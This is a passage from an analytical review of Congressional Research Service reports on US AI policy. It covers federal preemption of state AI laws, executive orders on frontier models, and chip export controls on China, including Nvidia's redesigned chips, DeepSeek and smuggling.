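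Mistakes in numbers and dates matter in a report about legal texts because readers use them to find the texts. On page 9 of the Congressional Research Service PDF, Harris attributes the list of agencies' AI uses to E.O. 13906, but the footnotes have the right number, 13960. On page 23, the report dates E.O. 13859 to November 2020, but the order was issued in February 2019, and the later date is that of a memorandum issued under it. The report also puts China's rules for labeling AI content in March 2024, a year early, although it cites articles from March 2025 that describe them as new. The Defense Department Insight misdates E.O. 14110 by ten days. None of these errors affects an argument, but CRS's reviewers missed them.

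### State laws and the failed moratorium

Between January and late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states introduced more than 1,000 bills that mentioned AI, including commemorative resolutions. California already required developers of generative AI to mark their models' output and disclose their training data. Its governor had vetoed a bill to make developers test the largest models before release. Colorado had passed a broader consumer protection law.

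Congress can override such laws through preemption. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that this power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether.

In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium of this kind as section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted generally applicable laws, so a state could presumably still have prosecuted a fraud committed with AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200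 state laws, including deepfake bans and rules for self-driving vehicles.

Supporters of the moratorium in the technology industry wanted to avoid different rules in every state. Congress had done something similar for airlines in 1978, when it deregulated fares and routes and stopped states from regulating them instead. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the airline law covered only "rates, routes, or services", whereas the moratorium covered almost any regulation of AI itself. An equally broad aviation law would have stopped states from enforcing any rule that regulated airplanes.

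The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal infrastructure money, according to *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bloomberg Government describes the final version as a five-year ban. Senators still removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*.

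Harris's report of June 4 came out between the two votes but does not mention the moratorium. It presents the critics' case against the "patchwork" of state laws, which is that companies have to check their compliance state by state and that the cost falls hardest on small firms with few lawyers. It leaves out the case for state laws, for example that states can respond to harms while Congress has not passed a law. The omission is surprising because the agency's managers have long insisted on balance. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, treats the conflict between central power and state autonomy as the main issue.

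CRS does not appear to have published any analysis of the moratorium. The November 2026 CRS index has no title about it or about preemption. The closest is a Legal Sidebar on state liability rules for AI in health care. The index excludes products that discuss AI only briefly, so a general report on preemption could cover the subject, and CRS attorneys may have advised Members in confidential memoranda. But public CRS work could have clarified legal questions for senators before they voted, such as which state laws count as "generally applicable". Lack of time does not fully explain the apparent absence, because in 2026 CRS published on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic within two weeks.

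### The 2025 order against state laws

House Republican leaders returned to preemption of state AI laws in November 2025, when they considered adding it to the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Congress left it out. On December 11 President Trump signed E.O. 14365, which targets state AI laws through executive agencies instead. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, gives the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and directs agencies to consider restricting grants.

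An executive order cannot do everything an act of Congress can, and lawyers at Gibson Dunn thought President Trump's order on state AI laws was unlikely to provide a legal basis for broad preemption. They advised companies to keep complying with state laws (Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*). The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but no other agency met the order's March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

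Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state laws on developers' liability, and that the effort could fail for lack of consensus. A new preemption bill was circulating by June. CRS's index has no title on E.O. 14365, so Congress had to look elsewhere for public analysis on this question.

### The 2026 order on frontier models

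CRS did explain the next major order, E.O. 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Five weeks later, CRS published a two-page primer, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) (IF13268). The order provides less control than that title suggests. Companies may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, but the order does not require them to.

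The primer compares the order with E.O. 14110 only briefly, noting that some tasks are similar and that the emphasis has moved from safety, such as alignment with human values, to security, such as protection from cyberattacks. Harris had described the same shift a year earlier. CRS's accounts of the two orders show further differences.

| | E.O. 14110 (2023) | E.O. 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Report on training, testing and data ownership | Offer new models for a 30-day review |
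| Compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Which models | At first, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Covered frontier models", chosen by cyber capabilities |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Agencies led by the National Security Agency, using classified tests |

Good tests of what a model can do are a better way to find dangerous models than counting the operations used to train them. But the public cannot see classified tests, and the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, with the definition due by August 1. According to the primer, major developers might also decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also hold sensitive details about many models in one place, which could attract attackers.

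The primer handles deadlines much as the 2023 guide did. Five of the order's nine tasks were due on July 2, a week before the primer was published, and it gives the due date for each but not whether the agencies met it. It does identify a funding problem with one task, a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury Department, which leads the project, had not specifically requested funds for it for fiscal 2027.

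Congress's main choice is whether to keep the review voluntary or require tests before release. The primer suggests weighing that choice alongside the administration's other actions, including its demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that know the government may take such actions could feel pressure to join the review, even though the order describes it as voluntary.

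## Reports on chip export controls and Chinese AI

Since 2022 the United States has also tried to control AI by requiring a government license to export advanced chips to China. CRS analysts who cover these controls use trade rules, customs figures and companies' statements.

### Why chips matter

*Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (IF12497), a 2023 report by CRS analyst Manpreet Singh, explains that AI models generally become more accurate with more training data, and that more data takes more computation. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The most important features of such a chip are how many operations it performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with the other chips in its cluster.

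Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing them, and in 2023 only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea could manufacture the most advanced designs. Most chip factories also use American equipment, so US rules can apply to factories abroad. A government can therefore restrict chips more easily than software, which people can copy at almost no cost.

Singh also noted that the rules covered the sale of chips, but Chinese AI companies could still train models on the same chips by renting them from a cloud service, inside or outside China. Singh suggested that Congress might let the Commerce Department regulate cloud providers.

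The gap stayed open for three more years. On November 19, 2026, a rule took effect that requires a license for chips that the seller knows will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Karen Sutter, a Congressional Research Service specialist in Asian trade, gives the fullest account of the controls in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (R48642, 2025). The first Trump administration mostly restricted particular companies, such as Huawei, by putting them on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In October 2022, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of whole classes of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, it extended the controls to chips that Nvidia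 had designed to fall just below the first limits. In December 2024, it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 more companies to the Entity List.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners needed no licenses, most other countries faced caps on computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused licenses. The rule would also have limited Chinese use of foreign cloud services. Sutter lists the rule as rescinded in 2025, but Morrison Foerster explains that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and removed most of it only in November 2026.

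The second Trump administration both tightened and loosened the controls in 2025. It listed 65 more Chinese companies and required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip. It also required a license for chip-design software, then dropped that requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds.

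### How a chip falls above or below the line

The October 2022 rule required a license for chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second when exchanging data with other chips. Singh gives the first threshold as 600 trillion operations per second, which is equivalent for 8-bit numbers (600 × 8 = 4,800).

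Nvidia's specifications put the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which calculated just as fast, with the same score of 4,992, but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally sell it without a license.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. The new rule covered the A800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, below that threshold.

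| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 tests | Under the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2023 rule also set lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. One of these limits began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 32 points below it. Nvidia had reduced the processing performance that the rule measured but kept fast memory, which the score does not include. That memory makes the H20 well suited to running models after training.

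Nvidia had a strong reason to keep redesigning its chips because China accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. It sold the A800 and the more powerful H800 for about a year before BIS restricted them. After the H20 came under export controls in 2025, Nvidia began work on two more chips for China, the B30 and B40.

### The gaps Sutter identifies

Sutter's report also describes gaps in the controls other than redesigned chips. The Entity List covers companies by name, so a company can escape it by reorganizing. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget smartphone brand, to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and reportedly moved some research teams with it. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to buying American technology. Huawei also used other design firms as intermediaries to have TSMC make its Ascend AI chips.

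Listing a company does not stop all sales to it, either. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly approved licenses worth more than $100 billion for exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both on the list. New rules also take time to write, which gives Chinese buyers a chance to stockpile. An exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew about where its goods would end up.

### What changed between August and September 2025

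Sutter expanded R48642 from nine pages on August 22 to eleven on September 19. The additions include a table of Nvidia's modified chips and two cases involving American suppliers. Cadence, a maker of design software, had pleaded guilty to selling to a Chinese military university, and the Justice Department was investigating Applied Materials over equipment sales to SMIC.

Sutter also added more on China's countermeasures. Chinese regulators had approved a merger in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025 they announced that Nvidia had broken the approval's terms. They had also effectively blacklisted the B40.

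In both versions, the questions for Congress include whether the government may lawfully take a share of chip sales, and both suggest writing BIS's rules into law. In September, Sutter added that this would serve "to counter PRC and industry pressure to dilute or reverse such rules". CRS analysts usually attribute a reason like that to one side of a debate, but Sutter states it directly. A bill mentioned in the August version, requiring BIS to report annually on its licensing, had become law by September, and Sutter suggested that Congress check that the reports contain enough detail. Other options were to require a study of the quality of Chinese chips and to consider further controls.

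Some dates in the report need checking. The new table puts the first control on the H20 in May 2025, but a footnote cites an April company filing about it. The table also dates the H20's approval to July, while the main text gives August.

### The DeepSeek primer

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. Many people took it as evidence that the chip export controls had failed. Six months later, the CRS report *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (IF13051, 2025) reviewed the company's claims.

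The best-known claim is that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, for less than $5.6 million on 2,048 H800 chips. An outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $79 million. CRS attributes the lower figure to DeepSeek's technical paper, calls the savings "purported" and writes that the company "claims to have used" H800s. It adds that some analysts thought the figure covered only chip rental, not the tens of millions of dollars needed to buy the chips. CRS could have been firmer, because DeepSeek's own paper states that the figure assumes a rental price and excludes earlier research and experiments. Comparing it with the GPT-4 estimate is therefore a poor way to judge which company was more efficient.

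The primer reports a debate over whether the controls slow AI development abroad or have instead "spurred more cost-effective approaches", but draws no conclusion. It also mentions federal inquiries into whether DeepSeek obtained banned chips through Singapore, and speculation that the company might rent chips in Southeast Asia.

If DeepSeek's account is true, its success shows mainly that the 2022 limits were too loose. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and its main handicap was a slower link to other chips. DeepSeek developed a method that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, which supports the idea that the controls encouraged efficiency. But American companies can use the same method on more and better chips. By Nvidia's specifications, DeepSeek's cluster would score about 32 million in total. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above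 12 million, so a Chinese company could no longer rely on renting such a cluster abroad.

### The H200 decision and its legality

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the government received a 25% cut. The H200 scores 15,832, almost seven times as much as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse licenses to export such chips to China. In January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory speed. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

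The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government collects the 25% as an import tariff. In *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) (LSB11409), CRS attorneys Christopher Zirpoli and Jennifer Elsea raise three questions about whether this is legal.

- **Trade law.** Section 232 of a 1962 act lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. But the tariff exempts most chips for American use, so it may fall only on chips that enter the country for testing and then leave for China.
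- **Export law.** A 2018 act bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an export license application. No court appears to have interpreted that ban.
- **The Constitution.** The Export Clause forbids taxes on exports. The government collects this tariff on import, but a court might still find that it directly burdens the later export.

Zirpoli and Elsea also give the administration's best replies, which are that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use and that a company could avoid it by making chips in the United States. They do not predict who would win, and a court may never decide. Chip companies have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licenses if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware, but only to see company records. The attorneys conclude that Congress's response may settle the matter in practice. One bill, H.R. 6875, would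 generally require Congress to approve such licenses.

Few H200s reached China in the first months. A Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Beijing had already refused most deliveries.

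### Smuggling

License records do not cover smuggled chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang, Nvidia's reinstated chief executive, acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China. He told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

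Both statements can be true, because an exporter that sells to a buyer in Southeast Asia without knowing the chips will go on to China may not have broken the rules. Sutter had described this weakness. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and the Justice Department is also investigating (AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

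### Whether the controls work

Supporters believe that the controls slow China, whose military could also use the chips. McGuire (2025), who helped develop export controls at the White House and State Department, told a House subcommittee that they are among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. The smuggling shows that the controls don't stop every chip, but it also gives this view some support, because buyers probably wouldn't take the risk if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

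Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own industry. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the controls have made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and have "clearly accelerated" the country's drive for self-reliance. Huang has argued that giving up the Chinese market hurts the American technology industry.

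Sutter reports that US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024. The fall is consistent with the controls having had an effect, but trade data cannot settle the question. The figures exclude American equipment sold through other countries, and they cannot be used to determine what Chinese companies would have bought, or built for themselves, without the controls.

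China was pursuing self-reliance in chips before the controls, and in 2014 its government set a goal of leading the world in chips by 2030. Its refusal of most H200s suggests that looser rules would not make it rely on Nvidia again. But China refused those chips after three years of restrictions, so the refusal is weak evidence of what it would have done if Nvidia's sales had never been restricted.

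Both sides may be partly right, because chip controls and equipment controls have different effects. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies have less computing power now and more reason to buy from Huawei. How quickly Huawei can meet that demand depends on the chipmaking equipment its suppliers can get. The chairmen of two House committees have warned of gaps in the equipment controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). If those gaps are large, the chip controls are more likely to speed up China's self-reliance.
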